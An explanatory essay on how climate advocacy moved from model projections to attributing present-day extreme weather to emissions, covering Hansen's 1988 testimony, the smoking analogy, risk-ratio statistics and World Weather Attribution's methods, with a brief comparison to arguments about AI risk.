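# Climate advocacy's shift from projected future harm to attributed present-day harms, and what it suggests for AI risk advocacy

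## Two ways to argue that a technology is dangerous

Climate advocates try to persuade the public and governments to limit the warming caused by greenhouse gas emissions. They reached a wide audience in the late 1980s, around the time the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate. At that time they mostly asked people to act on climate models' projections of what further emissions would do over the coming decades. Since 2004, researchers have also estimated how much past emissions changed particular heatwaves, floods and storms, and campaigners, journalists and lawyers have used those estimates. People in the younger movement that warns about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to speak mainly of a catastrophe that has not happened or of damage that AI systems are doing now. The climate movement offers a large precedent for that choice.

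"Emissions will make heatwaves more common" and "emissions made this heatwave more likely" are different claims, though they can sound alike. A campaigner can have good evidence for either one and almost none for the other.

### Evidence about the future and evidence about the past

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one place over hours or days. Climate is the pattern of weather over a long period, by convention about thirty years. It includes how hot July usually is in London and how often it is far hotter than that. Some years would be hotter than others even without human influence, which scientists call natural variability. Some of this variability is chance, because day-to-day weather is chaotic, and some comes from identifiable sources such as volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun's output, or El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. So nobody can learn much about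 the effect of emissions from one hot summer.

"Emissions will make heatwaves more common" is a projection, a model's estimate of future conditions under a stated assumption, such as a path of emissions. To defend it, a scientist needs a physical account of how greenhouse gases trap heat, a model that reproduces the past climate reasonably well, and an assumption about how much people will emit. They don't need to point to a heatwave that has already happened. If governments cut emissions and the heat never arrives, the projection was not wrong, because it assumed higher emissions. A projection is also hard to check in time, because observations can confirm it only once the warming has happened. Until then, listeners have to trust the model.

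The claim "Emissions made this heatwave more likely" is about something that has already happened, and it relies on detection and attribution. Detection means showing that an observed change is larger than natural variation would probably produce. Attribution means estimating how much a given cause contributed to an observed change or event. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025) explains the reasoning for global temperature. Scientists simulate the climate of the industrial era with natural influences alone, and again with human influences added. Both simulated curves stay close to the measured temperature until about 1930. After that, the measurements follow only the curve that includes human influences.

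Attribution came later than projection. Tandon (2024) recounts in *Q&A*, published by Carbon Brief, that in 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, described attribution as "linking cause and effect". The IPCC judged that it could not yet attribute even a large part of the observed warming to the enhanced greenhouse effect. By 2001, it reported that studies consistently found a human signal in the previous 35 to 50 years of records. For about a decade, anyone who wanted action on emissions had to rely on projections because scientists had not yet firmly tied the observed warming to its cause.

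Attributing a single hot day to human influence is harder still. Statisticians at the Royal Statistical Society use the example of Heathrow airport, where the year's highest temperature passed 35°C in one year between 1960 and 1991 and in six years between 1992 and 2024. They related each year's maximum to the global average temperature and estimated that the chance of passing 35°C in a given year was 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025. They say that attributing the rise in the simple counts to human influence requires assuming that only human factors differed between the two periods. The counts would also reflect anything else that changed.

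To judge how fossil fuels affected the heat at Heathrow that year, we would need to know how hot it would have been if nobody had burned them. Researchers call the world without the cause in question the counterfactual world, and they compare the real world with it. They can't observe it directly. Wehner (2023) points out in *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change* that medical researchers can give one group of patients the treatment and another a placebo, but there is only one Earth. Climate scientists therefore run models with and without the greenhouse gases.

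Wehner's example is the Texas summer of 2011, which was about 2.5°C warmer than average. At the time, a summer that hot could be expected roughly once in thirty years. Calculating directly from simulations of a world without human influence gives once in 66 million years. Wehner advises against publishing any such figure because it extrapolates much too far, and instead gives a lower bound, that climate change made the heat at least sixteen times as likely.

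An attribution claim needs a good record of past weather, a definition of the event, and usually a model that can reproduce that type of event. Campaigners who argue from damage already done therefore still rely on models. Anyone can check that a heatwave happened, but estimating how much emissions contributed to it requires a comparison with a world without those emissions, which nobody has observed.

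Scientists can also have evidence for a future harm without being able to attribute a present one to the same cause. In August 2017 the Brahmaputra river flooded in Bangladesh, affecting the homes and livelihoods of nearly seven million people. *Reporting extreme weather and climate change*, a guide for journalists by Clarke and Otto, explains that scientists could not tell whether warming had influenced the rainfall, because the rainfall records were short and sulphate pollution over South Asia cools the region and hides part of the warming. The same guide projects that rain of that kind will become about 70% more likely at 2°C of global warming, and the missing attribution was not evidence against this projection. A campaigner in Dhaka in 2017 therefore had a respectable argument about future floods but could say nothing firm about whether warming had contributed to the current one.

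Natural variability can also make attribution difficult. Southeast Europe had a severe cold spell in January 2017, but temperatures there vary so much from year to year that scientists could not quantify the effect of warming. Clarke and Otto still call it unequivocal that the same weather would have been colder in the past.

The US National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) places the highest confidence in findings about extreme heat and cold and about heavy rain over large areas. It places the lowest confidence in findings about thunderstorms and tornadoes, which most global models are too coarse to simulate, and about events with few observational records, a common problem in the Global South. A movement that cited only attributed damage would therefore mostly discuss the harms that are easiest to measure, in the countries with the best weather records.

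### Smoking, lung cancer and the single case

After a disaster, reporters tend to ask whether climate change caused it. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) calls that question badly posed, because most extreme events could have occurred without human influence, though less often, and all of them also depend on other conditions. Instead of asking whether climate change caused Hurricane Sandy, which struck the northeastern United States in 2012, the committee suggests asking how much human influence raised the odds of a storm with winds above 65 knots coming ashore in northern New Jersey. Scientists can answer this, but the answer applies to a class of storms that includes Sandy rather than to Sandy specifically.

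Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty with tobacco. There is no serious doubt that smoking causes most lung cancer, but most smokers never get the disease and some patients never smoked. According to the CDC's *Lung Cancer Risk Factors*, smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer or die of it, and smoking is linked to about 80% of US lung cancer deaths. In *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers*, a study of European men, the risk of developing it by age 75 was around 14 to 16% for current smokers in Germany, Britain and Italy, against 0.2 to 0.6% for men who had never smoked. According to the American Cancer Society, more than 12% of newly diagnosed Americans never smoked.

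The philosopher Broadbent (2015) explains in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that no medical test can settle whether smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer, so the answer has to come from the figures for the group. Suppose smokers in some population are twenty times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease. Of twenty smokers who have it, on average one would have fallen ill anyway, but nobody can tell which one. For a smoker drawn at random from these patients, the probability that smoking caused the cancer is therefore at least 95%. Broadbent says "at least" because smoking may have contributed even in the patient who would have developed cancer without it.

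Clarke and Otto use the same comparison for weather but are more cautious. They write that one would not say cigarettes caused a heavy smoker's lung cancer, only that the damage from them made it more likely. Broadbent's arithmetic supports a stronger claim, at least for smoking. How much stronger depends on the size of the effect. If smoking raises the risk twentyfold, it is close to certain that smoking caused the cancer. If warming has only doubled the chance of a flood, the same reasoning gives an even chance that the flood would not have happened without warming, and a careful speaker would say only that warming made it more likely.

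Courts do not always accept evidence of risk in a group as proof of what caused one patient's disease. In January 2026, the Seoul High Court (2026) dismissed a claim by South Korea's public health insurer, which wanted tobacco companies to repay 53.3 billion won for treating 3,465 long-term smokers with cancer of the lung or larynx. The judges held that the insurer had only paid benefits it owed by law, and that it had not proved the cigarettes defective or the companies' conduct unlawful. They said they did not need to rule on causation, but discussed it anyway. The insurer had cited a 21.7-fold risk for one type of lung cancer. The judges answered that epidemiology explains disease in groups, and that applying its results to one person assumes that the person is average. They wanted evidence about each patient's exposure, earlier health, habits and family history. The insurer has vowed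 to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to The Examination's *Tobacco companies win — again — in South Korean lawsuit over costs* (2026).

Broadbent had already criticised this reasoning when the South Korean Supreme Court used it in an earlier decision, which the High Court followed. The possibility of another cause rules out certainty, but civil courts normally ask only whether something is more probable than not, and a twentyfold risk easily meets that standard. Broadbent is right about the arithmetic, but the judges have a point about averages, because his estimate holds only for typical patients and these included people who had worked in coal mines and asbestos factories.

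*Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2021), by a philosopher of science and a climate scientist, takes a bolder position on single cases. It defends reasoning from general knowledge to one event as ordinary deduction. If every apple in a basket is red, then an apple taken from it unseen is red. This works well for the thawing of frozen ground in Alaska, which follows closely from regional warming. Wildfire also needs a spark and depends on how people manage the forest, and Lloyd and Shepherd note that the IPCC claims only a raised risk. For a smoker with lung cancer, the conclusion that smoking caused it is very probable but not certain, as if nineteen out of twenty apples in the basket were red.

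An important limit of the comparison with smoking is that climate scientists have no unwarmed Earth to compare with this one, whereas epidemiologists could compare smokers with millions of people who had never smoked. Some climate scientists, whose view the National Academies reported in 2016, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether warming affected a given event, because every event now takes place in an altered atmosphere. One can still ask how much warming changed the odds of the event.

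### The choice for AI advocates

People who warn about AI also argue from both the future and the present. Here, an AI catastrophe means a future loss of control over AI systems, or misuse of them, on a scale up to human extinction. Present AI harm is damage that AI systems are documented or alleged to have already done, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, a fraud that used a cloned voice, or a suicide that a family blames on a chatbot. Some advocates talk mainly about catastrophe, some mainly about present harm, and many about both. They have argued for years over whether focusing on one draws attention away from the other.

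The climate terms carry over to AI to some extent. People who warn of an AI catastrophe are asking others to act before the event, as with a climate projection, but they have no long record of past catastrophes against which to test a model. A claim of present harm starts from something that happened, but it also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a person who died after months of conversation with a chatbot would have died without it. Arguing from damage already done may require different evidence, persuade different people and support different laws. In climate, present and future harms are physically linked, because the gases that worsened the last heatwave will worsen the next one. It is much less clear whether a faulty face match or a harmful chatbot has any such link to a loss of control over AI.

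## The climate warnings of 1988 and 1989

Most of James Hansen's testimony to the US Senate's energy committee on 23 June 1988 concerned warming that had already happened, though it is easy to remember it as a prediction. Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a climate-modelling centre in New York. He spoke during a severe drought in the Midwest, on a day when the temperature in Washington reached about 100°F (38°C).

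### What Hansen told the senators

In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, the record of the hearing, Hansen (1988) concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began about a century earlier. He also concluded that the warming was large enough to ascribe to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that in his model the effect was already strong enough to begin changing the probability of extreme events such as summer heatwaves. The first two conclusions were about the present, while the third covered the summers of both the late 1980s and the next decade.

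Hansen argued that greenhouse gases had caused the warming, because it was too large to be natural variability and matched what those gases should produce. By 1987 the global temperature was almost 0.4°C above its 1950 to 1980 average. In *1988*, a chapter of a draft memoir, Hansen (2021) explains that yearly temperatures typically differed from their thirty-year average by 0.13°C, so the warming was about three times the usual fluctuation. He put the probability of so much warming by chance at about 1%, and told the senators he was 99% confident that it was "a real warming trend".

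Hansen's 99% referred to whether the warming was more than chance, not to its cause, since a gradual brightening of the sun would also produce a real trend. He relied on other evidence to link the warming to greenhouse gases. The observed warming was about as large as his model gave for the rise in those gases. The stratosphere, the layer of air above about ten miles, also seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed, which greenhouse gases would explain but a brighter sun would not. He told the senators that some of these signs were "at best just beginning to emerge". In the memoir he adds that measurements since the late 1970s had shown little change in the sun, and that two large volcanic eruptions had cooled the planet for only a few years.

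Even the 1% figure assumed that the thirty years over which Hansen had measured natural variability were long enough to capture its full range. A natural swing lasting a century or more would hardly show in that time.

For heatwaves, he counted a summer as hot if it was as warm as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so the probability of a hot summer in that period was 33% by definition. His model put the probability for Washington at 55 to 70% by the 1990s, and he interpolated to get roughly 40 to 60% for the late 1980s. Later researchers would express such a change as a ratio of the two probabilities. He explained the change to the public with two large dice. The die for 1951 to 1980 had two red sides for hot summers, two white for average ones and two blue for cool ones, while the die for the end of the century had four red sides.

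Hansen said only that the greenhouse effect made heatwaves and droughts more likely in the Midwest and Southeast, "even though we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". His model's maps for the 1980s showed almost as much of the world cooler than normal in a given month as warmer. Only the maps for a few decades later showed warmth nearly everywhere.

### What the public heard

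Reporters did not all make the same mistake. Associated Press' *AP Was There* (2018) reprints a version of the agency's original story, which opens by saying that people can't blame the current drought on the greenhouse effect. But the same story gives 1% as the chance that Hansen was wrong about the cause of the warming. The New York Times also applied his 99% figure to the cause, in a passage that Lipsky quotes in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a history of climate denial. Hansen still regards the New York Times story as accurate. People who know the subject well have continued to make this mistake. Gavin Schmidt was directing Hansen's old institute when he wrote *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018). Both he and O'Donnell (2000), in *Of loaded dice and heated arguments*, describe Hansen as 99% certain of the cause.

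Hansen writes that most news stories, including those on television, reported that he had blamed the drought itself on the greenhouse effect. One New Jersey newspaper ran the headline "Pollution raised risk of drought", which is close to what he had said, but added below it that a NASA expert blamed the greenhouse effect. The weather made such misunderstandings likely. In *Global Warming*, his May 1989 testimony to a House subcommittee, Schneider recalls that for months the news media had run pictures of drought, forest fires and floods beside stories about greenhouse gases. A reader without scientific training could hardly avoid connecting them.

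The public response was large. American newspapers printed ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025). The share of American adults who said in surveys that they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 38% in 1981 to 58% in September 1988. Four days after the hearing, 300 scientists and policymakers from 48 countries met in Toronto and called for restrictions on greenhouse gases. George Bush, then running for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills that year, and Grist (2008) reports that none became law.

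It is hard to say how much of this was due to Hansen's argument. He had testified to the same committee in November 1987, using some of the same maps, and reporters took little notice. Afterwards he told Senate staff that a hearing in hot weather might get more attention. Senator Timothy Wirth, who arranged the 1988 hearing, said in a 2007 television interview that his staff had picked a date likely to be hot and opened the windows the night before to defeat the air conditioning. He later withdrew the story, and the Washington Post concluded in 2015 that a bill's timetable had determined the date. Lipsky thinks Wirth's original story was true. Either way, the contrast with 1987 suggests that the heat drew more attention than the reasoning did. The comparison is imperfect, because in 1988 Hansen also spoke more boldly and had several more months of record warmth to report.

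Attention fell once ordinary weather returned, and the next winter was cold, but coverage remained well above its early-1980s level. Schneider had worried during the summer that people convinced of global warming by a drought would stop believing in it during the next cold, wet season.

### Objections from other scientists

Many people thought Hansen had blamed the 1988 drought on warming, so research that pointed to another cause seemed to refute him. Later that year, Kevin Trenberth and colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research calculated that unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific might have bent the jet stream and steered storms away from the United States. Newspapers reported that the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought. Schneider called the resulting debate artificial. He knew of no qualified atmospheric scientist who had blamed the drought on greenhouse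 gases, and Trenberth's group also expected those gases to make such droughts more frequent.

Other complaints concerned things Hansen really had said. He had explained heat in the Midwest to the senators by saying that the Atlantic warms more slowly than the land, which builds up high pressure along the coast and draws warm air inland. Jerry Namias, a highly respected weather forecaster, was furious at the suggestion that greenhouse gases had played any part in the drought. In his memoir, Hansen concedes that he should have left this explanation out, because his model did not simulate changes in ocean currents and was too coarse to analyze one region reliably. At the time, he refused to issue a clarification because he did not accept Namias's position and feared that news of a small flaw would cast doubt on the rest of his testimony.

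The more serious disagreement was about whether scientists could already detect the human effect on climate. On the morning of the hearing, Hansen attended a NASA meeting where Ichtiaque Rasool, the chief scientist for earth sciences, said that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have done so. Schneider agreed that the 1980s appeared to be the warmest decade on record. But he thought scientists would need "another decade or possibly 2" of observations to be sure, because temperature records had gaps and errors and nobody had good enough data on competing causes such as the sun and dust. He still expected the warming to continue.

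Patrick Michaels, a University of Virginia climatologist who became Hansen's most persistent critic, attacked the temperature record. Cities had grown up around many thermometers and raised their readings, and in the Washington Post in January 1989 he suggested that there might have been little or no global warming in the past century. Schneider answered by citing Tom Karl and Phil Jones, who had compared the global records with rural American weather stations and found that NASA's record overstated the warming of the United States by about 0.3°C. Even if the record for the whole world were as biased as the American part, about 0.5°C of the 0.8°C of global warming in NASA's record would remain. Michaels also mocked Hansen's forecast that 1988 would be the warmest year yet, but British researchers reported a few weeks later that it had been.

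Officials in the new Bush administration objected to claims about the future and about causes. When Hansen was preparing to testify again in May 1989, the White House budget office told him to add that his model's results were not "reliable predictions". It also wanted him to state that nobody knew how much of what was changing the climate was natural and how much came from human activities. Hansen warned Senator Al Gore, who was to chair the hearing, and the New York Times ran the story on its front page the morning Hansen testified.

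### Schneider's insurance and McKibben's loss

Schneider wanted action on emissions as much as Hansen did, but he based his case on different evidence. He set it out in testimony in May 1989, the year he also published a popular book, *Global Warming: Are We Entering the Greenhouse Century?* He said that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by about 25% since the Industrial Revolution, almost certainly because people burned fossil fuels and cleared forests, and that the planet had warmed by roughly half a degree. He thought the best reason to worry was the physics of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which scientists had tested for decades, and not this small warming.

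Most of the harm Schneider described was still to come. He gave a range of 1 to 10°C of warming by the end of the twenty-first century, because projections of greenhouse gases were uncertain by a factor of about three and the climate's response to them by a factor of two to three. He called a warming of several degrees within fifty years "a better-than-even bet", but doubted that reliable forecasts for particular regions would be possible for another twenty years. He defended the models on the grounds that they reproduced the cycle of the seasons, the climates of the ancient earth and the temperatures of Venus and Mars.

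Schneider thought that whether to act on such uncertain knowledge was a value judgement that science could not settle. He believed people should insure against a possible catastrophe, starting with measures such as energy efficiency that would be beneficial even if the warming turned out small. This argument did not depend on attributing the warm 1980s to humans, so someone who doubted that link could still accept it.

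In *The End of Nature*, published in 1989 as a New Yorker article and a book, the nature writer Bill McKibben described a loss that had already happened. In passages quoted by the American Institute of Physics, he argues that the meaning of the wind, the sun and the rain "has already changed". In his account, earlier pollution such as acid rain had seemed like a reversible addition to the natural world, but greenhouse gases had altered the whole atmosphere, so every cloud and breeze now bore a human imprint. He relied on climate models for physical changes still to come, such as rising seas.

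This argument was based on damage already done. The measured rise in carbon dioxide was enough to support it, without a long weather record or a comparison with an unwarmed world. But the damage was to an idea of nature as something independent of people. Readers who did not share that idea had lost nothing, and the argument included no farmer or flooded household whose loss others could recognise.

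### How the projections turned out

In his testimony, Hansen projected global temperature under three greenhouse gas scenarios. The table gives Gavin Schmidt's comparison of those projections with measurements from 1984 to 2017. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, measured in watts per square metre.

| Scenario | Assumption about greenhouse gases | Warming per decade | Forcing against later estimates |
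|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid growth continues | 0.33°C | Almost twice as high |
| B | Slower growth | 0.28°C | 20 to 30% too high |
| C | Drastic cuts end net growth by 2000 | 0.16°C | About 40% too low |
| Observed | | 0.19 to 0.21°C | |

The measured warming fell between scenarios B and C. RealClimate, the blog where Schmidt writes, extended the comparison to 2019 in *update day 2020* (2020), and the observations were still within the scenarios' range.

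How well Hansen did depends partly on which scenario one takes as his forecast, and he had described them inconsistently. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) quotes the scientific paper behind the testimony, where Hansen's team wrote that A must eventually prove "on the high side of reality" and that B was "perhaps the most plausible". But Hansen told the senators that A was "business as usual", so a listener could fairly have taken it for the forecast, and in A the world warmed more than 50% faster than it actually did. Michaels exploited this in later testimony to Congress by showing a graph from which he had erased B and C and claiming that the prediction was wrong by 300%.

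Scenario B is the fairer test, but it also projected too much warming, by at least a third. Much of the excess came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone and trap heat. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983 and assumed CFCs would keep growing, but in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Schmidt calculates that with the actual forcing, the model would have given 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade in scenario B, very close to the measurements.

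Hausfather and colleagues, including Schmidt, made the same correction more formally. They divided the warming in each projection by the increase in forcing over the same years, then multiplied the result by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This gives the warming each projection implies for a doubling, regardless of the emissions assumed. They calculated the same quantity from observations. By this measure, scenarios A and B both agree with the observations. Scenario C does not, but the method works poorly for it because its forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, very unlike the real path.

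Some critics reject the correction. *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, argues that Hansen's carbon dioxide forecast was quite close to reality, and that converting gas concentrations into forcing is part of what a model is meant to do, so a modeller should not get to correct the forcing afterwards. The principle is sound, but it does not apply to the main error in scenario B, which was the amount of CFCs. Hansen could not have computed from physics what governments would agree in Montreal. Still, anyone who planned in 1988 for scenario B's temperatures would have prepared for too much warming. Schmidt also suggests that the model was somewhat too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and about 3.6°C would have fitted better.

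Schneider's bet on several degrees within fifty years looks worse. At the rate measured between 1984 and 2017, fifty years bring about one degree.

### How the question of the cause was settled

Hansen turned out to be right about detection. Schmidt compared measured temperatures with modern simulations of the twentieth century that included only natural influences, and found that the measurements had left the simulated range by about 1978. Even if natural variability were twice as large as the simulations suggest, every year after 1985 would be far outside the expected natural range. Scientists did not have these simulations in 1988, and their estimates of natural variability were poorer. Schmidt writes that Hansen was going out on "a little bit of a limb", and Hansen's critics were reasonable to want more evidence.

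In 1990 the IPCC did not attribute the observed warming to human emissions because it was still no larger than natural variability might produce. It expected unequivocal detection to take a decade or more, much as Schneider had. In 1995 it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By then researchers were comparing the observed pattern of warming, across the globe and at different heights in the atmosphere, with the pattern models predicted for human emissions. Natural variability is less likely to produce that pattern than a rise in the average temperature.

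Later IPCC reports were firmer. In 2001 the panel judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it said human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the middle of the twentieth century. In 2021 it said human influence had unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Its best estimate was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, practically all the warming recorded over that period.

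## How scientists attribute a single weather event

In January 2003, floodwater from the Thames was about 30 centimetres from the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate scientist at the University of Oxford. A representative of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, said on the radio that global warming might make such floods more frequent, but that nobody could attribute this one to past emissions. Hansen had said much the same about the 1988 drought, and most climate scientists still agreed. Allen (2003) asked in *Liability for climate change*, a commentary in the journal Nature, whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate.

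That depended partly on whether attributing a single event was impossible in principle or, in Allen's words, "simply impossible at present". Allen suggested estimating how much emissions had changed the odds of the event. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists Can Now Blame Individual Natural Disasters on Climate Change*, he reasoned that if emissions had raised the risk of a flood tenfold, and the flood then happened, one could attribute 90% of the damage to those emissions.

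### The European heatwave of 2003

A test case came within months, when the summer of 2003 became the hottest on record in central and western Europe and the heat killed an estimated 20,000 people. *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) studied the average summer temperature over a large part of the continent. It used a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961 to 1990 average, which only 2003 had passed since records began in 1851, and compared how often simulated summers crossed it with and without human emissions.

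They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer. The Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives their central estimate as a fourfold increase, with a range of twofold to tenfold.

Stott and his co-authors called whether emissions had caused the heatwave "an ill-posed question", for the same reason that the National Academies gave in 2016. Inkstain's blog post *European Heat Wave* (2004) reproduces the passage. *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution* (Shepherd, 2016) notes that they left the summer of 2003 out of their calculation so that picking an extreme year would not bias the result. The estimate therefore applies to any summer above the threshold. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) still said that scientists could not attribute individual extreme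 events to outside influences, though they might be able to attribute a change in the probability of such events.

### Risk ratio and fraction of attributable risk

Researchers usually express results of this kind with two numbers. The risk ratio (RR) is the probability of the event in the actual climate, p₁, divided by its probability in the counterfactual one, p₀:

RR = p₁ / p₀

The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is the share of the event's present probability that is due to the cause:

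FAR = 1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 1 / RR

Allen's tenfold risk gives a FAR of 1 − 1/10, or 90%. A fourfold risk gives 75%.

Hansen's figures for Washington can go into the same formulas. With the probability of a hot summer rising from 33% to between 55 and 70% in the 1990s, the risk ratio is about 1.7 to 2.1 and the FAR is about 0.40 to 0.53. His 40 to 60% for the late 1980s gives a FAR of 0.18 to 0.45, which means the earlier climate would have produced at least 55 hot summers for every 100 in the late 1980s. His baseline was an earlier period, not a world without emissions, so these ratios leave out any effect that warming had already had by 1980.

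Suppose a river now has a 1 in 50 chance each year of flooding a town, and would have had a 1 in 200 chance without warming. The risk ratio is 4 and the FAR is 0.75. Over a thousand years, today's climate would produce about twenty such floods and the unwarmed climate about five. About fifteen of the twenty are therefore extra, but nobody can tell which ones, as with Broadbent's smokers.

The FAR compares numbers of floods, so the 0.75 does not mean that warming caused three-quarters of the water in any one flood. Tandon reports that researchers estimated a FAR of about three-quarters for the rainfall from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, but wrongly explains this as climate change being responsible for three-quarters of the rain. In *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, Smiley, Singh and colleagues report research that found warming had increased Harvey's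 rainfall by roughly 20 to 38%. If so, warming accounted for between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the rain that fell.

The FARs of different causes can also add up to more than one, so they are not shares of a single total. According to Climate Change Post, a 2016 study by Hauser and colleagues examined the 2010 heatwave in western Russia and found that dry soil had raised the risk of such heat sixfold. Climate change since 1960 had about tripled the risk, and the two together had raised it thirteenfold. The separate FARs are 0.83 and 0.67, which add up to 1.5. The sum exceeds one because many of the heatwaves needed both causes, so removing either would have prevented them, and both FARs count them in full.

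Shepherd connects this to the distinction between necessary and sufficient causes. A high FAR means that the event would probably not have happened without warming, but warming may not be enough to produce it. In the invented example, the warmed climate still has no flood in 49 years out of 50. Allen's rule for dividing up damage can therefore work, at best, as an average over many floods of the same kind.

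### How World Weather Attribution works

Academic journals can take months or years to publish a study, by which time most people have stopped asking about the event. World Weather Attribution (WWA), an international group of climate scientists, formed in 2015 to produce results within days or weeks. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) explains the method the group developed over some two dozen studies. It gives three reasons for working fast: to answer the public's questions, to help people prepare for the next event, and to increase support for cutting emissions by making climate change feel more immediate.

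Extreme weather occurs somewhere almost every day, so WWA first has to choose which event to study. It looks for disasters that have killed at least 100 people, or affected at least a million people or half of a country's population. Early death counts for heatwaves are unreliable, so WWA uses less direct measures to select heatwaves.

The researchers then define the event so that they can count how often it occurs. They pick a variable, an area and a period, such as the highest three-day average rainfall over the Seine basin between April and June. The observed value is the threshold, and any rainfall at least that heavy counts as the event. They try to choose the measure closest to what hurt people, provided that models can simulate it. For a 2015 drought in Ethiopia, they moved the northern edge of the study area from 14 to 13 degrees north after local experts told them about the influence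 of the Red Sea.

The next step is to estimate the event's probability from weather records. The team wants at least 50 years of data and preferably more than 100, but even a century is short for an event that occurs once in several hundred years. So the researchers fit a curve to the highest value in each year and use it to estimate the chance of values that are rare or missing in the record. Statisticians have a standard family of curves for this purpose, called the generalised extreme value distribution. Under it, the probability that a year's maximum exceeds x is

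P = 1 − exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ sets the position of the curve, σ sets how much the yearly maximum varies, and ξ sets how quickly very high values become rare. For heat, the researchers assume that σ and ξ stay constant and that the whole curve shifts as the world warms:

μ = μ₀ + αT

T is the global average temperature, smoothed over four years, and α is how many degrees local extremes rise for each degree of global warming. The researchers estimate α from the record. They calculate p₁ by putting today's T into the formula, and estimate p₀ by using the T of the late nineteenth century instead. The change in intensity is α times the difference between the two values of T. For rainfall, they stretch the curve in proportion instead of shifting it.

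For the hottest day of the year, ξ is usually negative, which gives the curve an upper limit. The limit rises with warming, so a temperature observed today can lie above the limit for 1900. The formula then gives a p₀ of zero and an infinite risk ratio. Van Oldenborgh and his co-authors do not trust their assumptions enough to take this result literally, and prefer to call such an event "extremely unlikely or virtually impossible" without warming.

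Poor records can produce false trends. At Bikaner in India, about 30% of the maximum temperatures from the 1970s are missing, while recent years are almost complete. This difference alone would make extreme heat appear 1.4 times as common now as in the 1970s. Even a real trend does not show what caused it, since irrigation and air pollution also change local temperatures.

The team uses climate models to identify the cause, but tests them first. It checks whether a model is detailed enough to produce the type of event, whether its extremes vary as much as real ones, and whether they arise from realistic weather. For small-scale extremes, these tests often eliminate half the models. Some models gave desert temperatures well above 70°C, and many apparently could not produce more than 200 to 300 millimetres of rain in a day. When no model passes, as with the 2017 floods in Sri Lanka, the team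 either abandons the study or publishes only the observed trend.

The researchers use the remaining models to compare the present climate with one without human emissions, or with the simulated climate of the late nineteenth century. Models tend to run somewhat too hot or too cold, so the team matches the event by its rarity rather than its temperature. If the observed temperature occurs once in a hundred years in the observations, the team uses whatever temperature occurs once in a hundred years in the model.

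The team then combines the observational and model results into an overall estimate with a range, treating every model that passed the tests as equally good. Shepherd warns that the spread between models does not measure how wrong they might all be, because they are not a random sample of possible climates. Before publishing, the researchers examine how exposed and vulnerable people were. The published statement usually gives the change in probability or intensity with a 95% confidence interval, and mentions other factors that made the disaster worse.

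### The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest

At the end of June 2021, temperatures rose far above 40°C in the northwestern United States and western Canada, a region where only about half of homes had air conditioning. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record, and wildfire spread there the next day. WWA published an analysis soon after the heatwave. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) is the peer-reviewed version.

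They defined the event by the year's highest daily maximum temperature, averaged over an area that included Seattle, Portland and Vancouver but left out the rainforest to the west and the dry country to the east. They chose this area because most of the affected people lived there, not because its weather was the most unusual. They used a single day's maximum because it is a standard measure that is easy to obtain from models, and because headlines had been about daily temperatures. They also examined five-day and ten-day averages in the observations, since longer heatwaves may be more dangerous to health, and found very similar trends in intensity.

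The heat was hard to fit to any curve because it exceeded the average yearly maximum at local weather stations by about 5°C and was far outside anything in the record. A curve fitted to earlier years can treat such heat as impossible even today. Nicholas Leach, an Oxford researcher who studied the same heatwave, told Tandon that the probability is then zero both with and without warming, "so you can't say a lot". Philip and colleagues estimated that the heatwave was roughly a once-in-1,000-years event in the climate of 2021 by assuming that it belonged to the same distribution as earlier ones. They stress that they could not state this with confidence.

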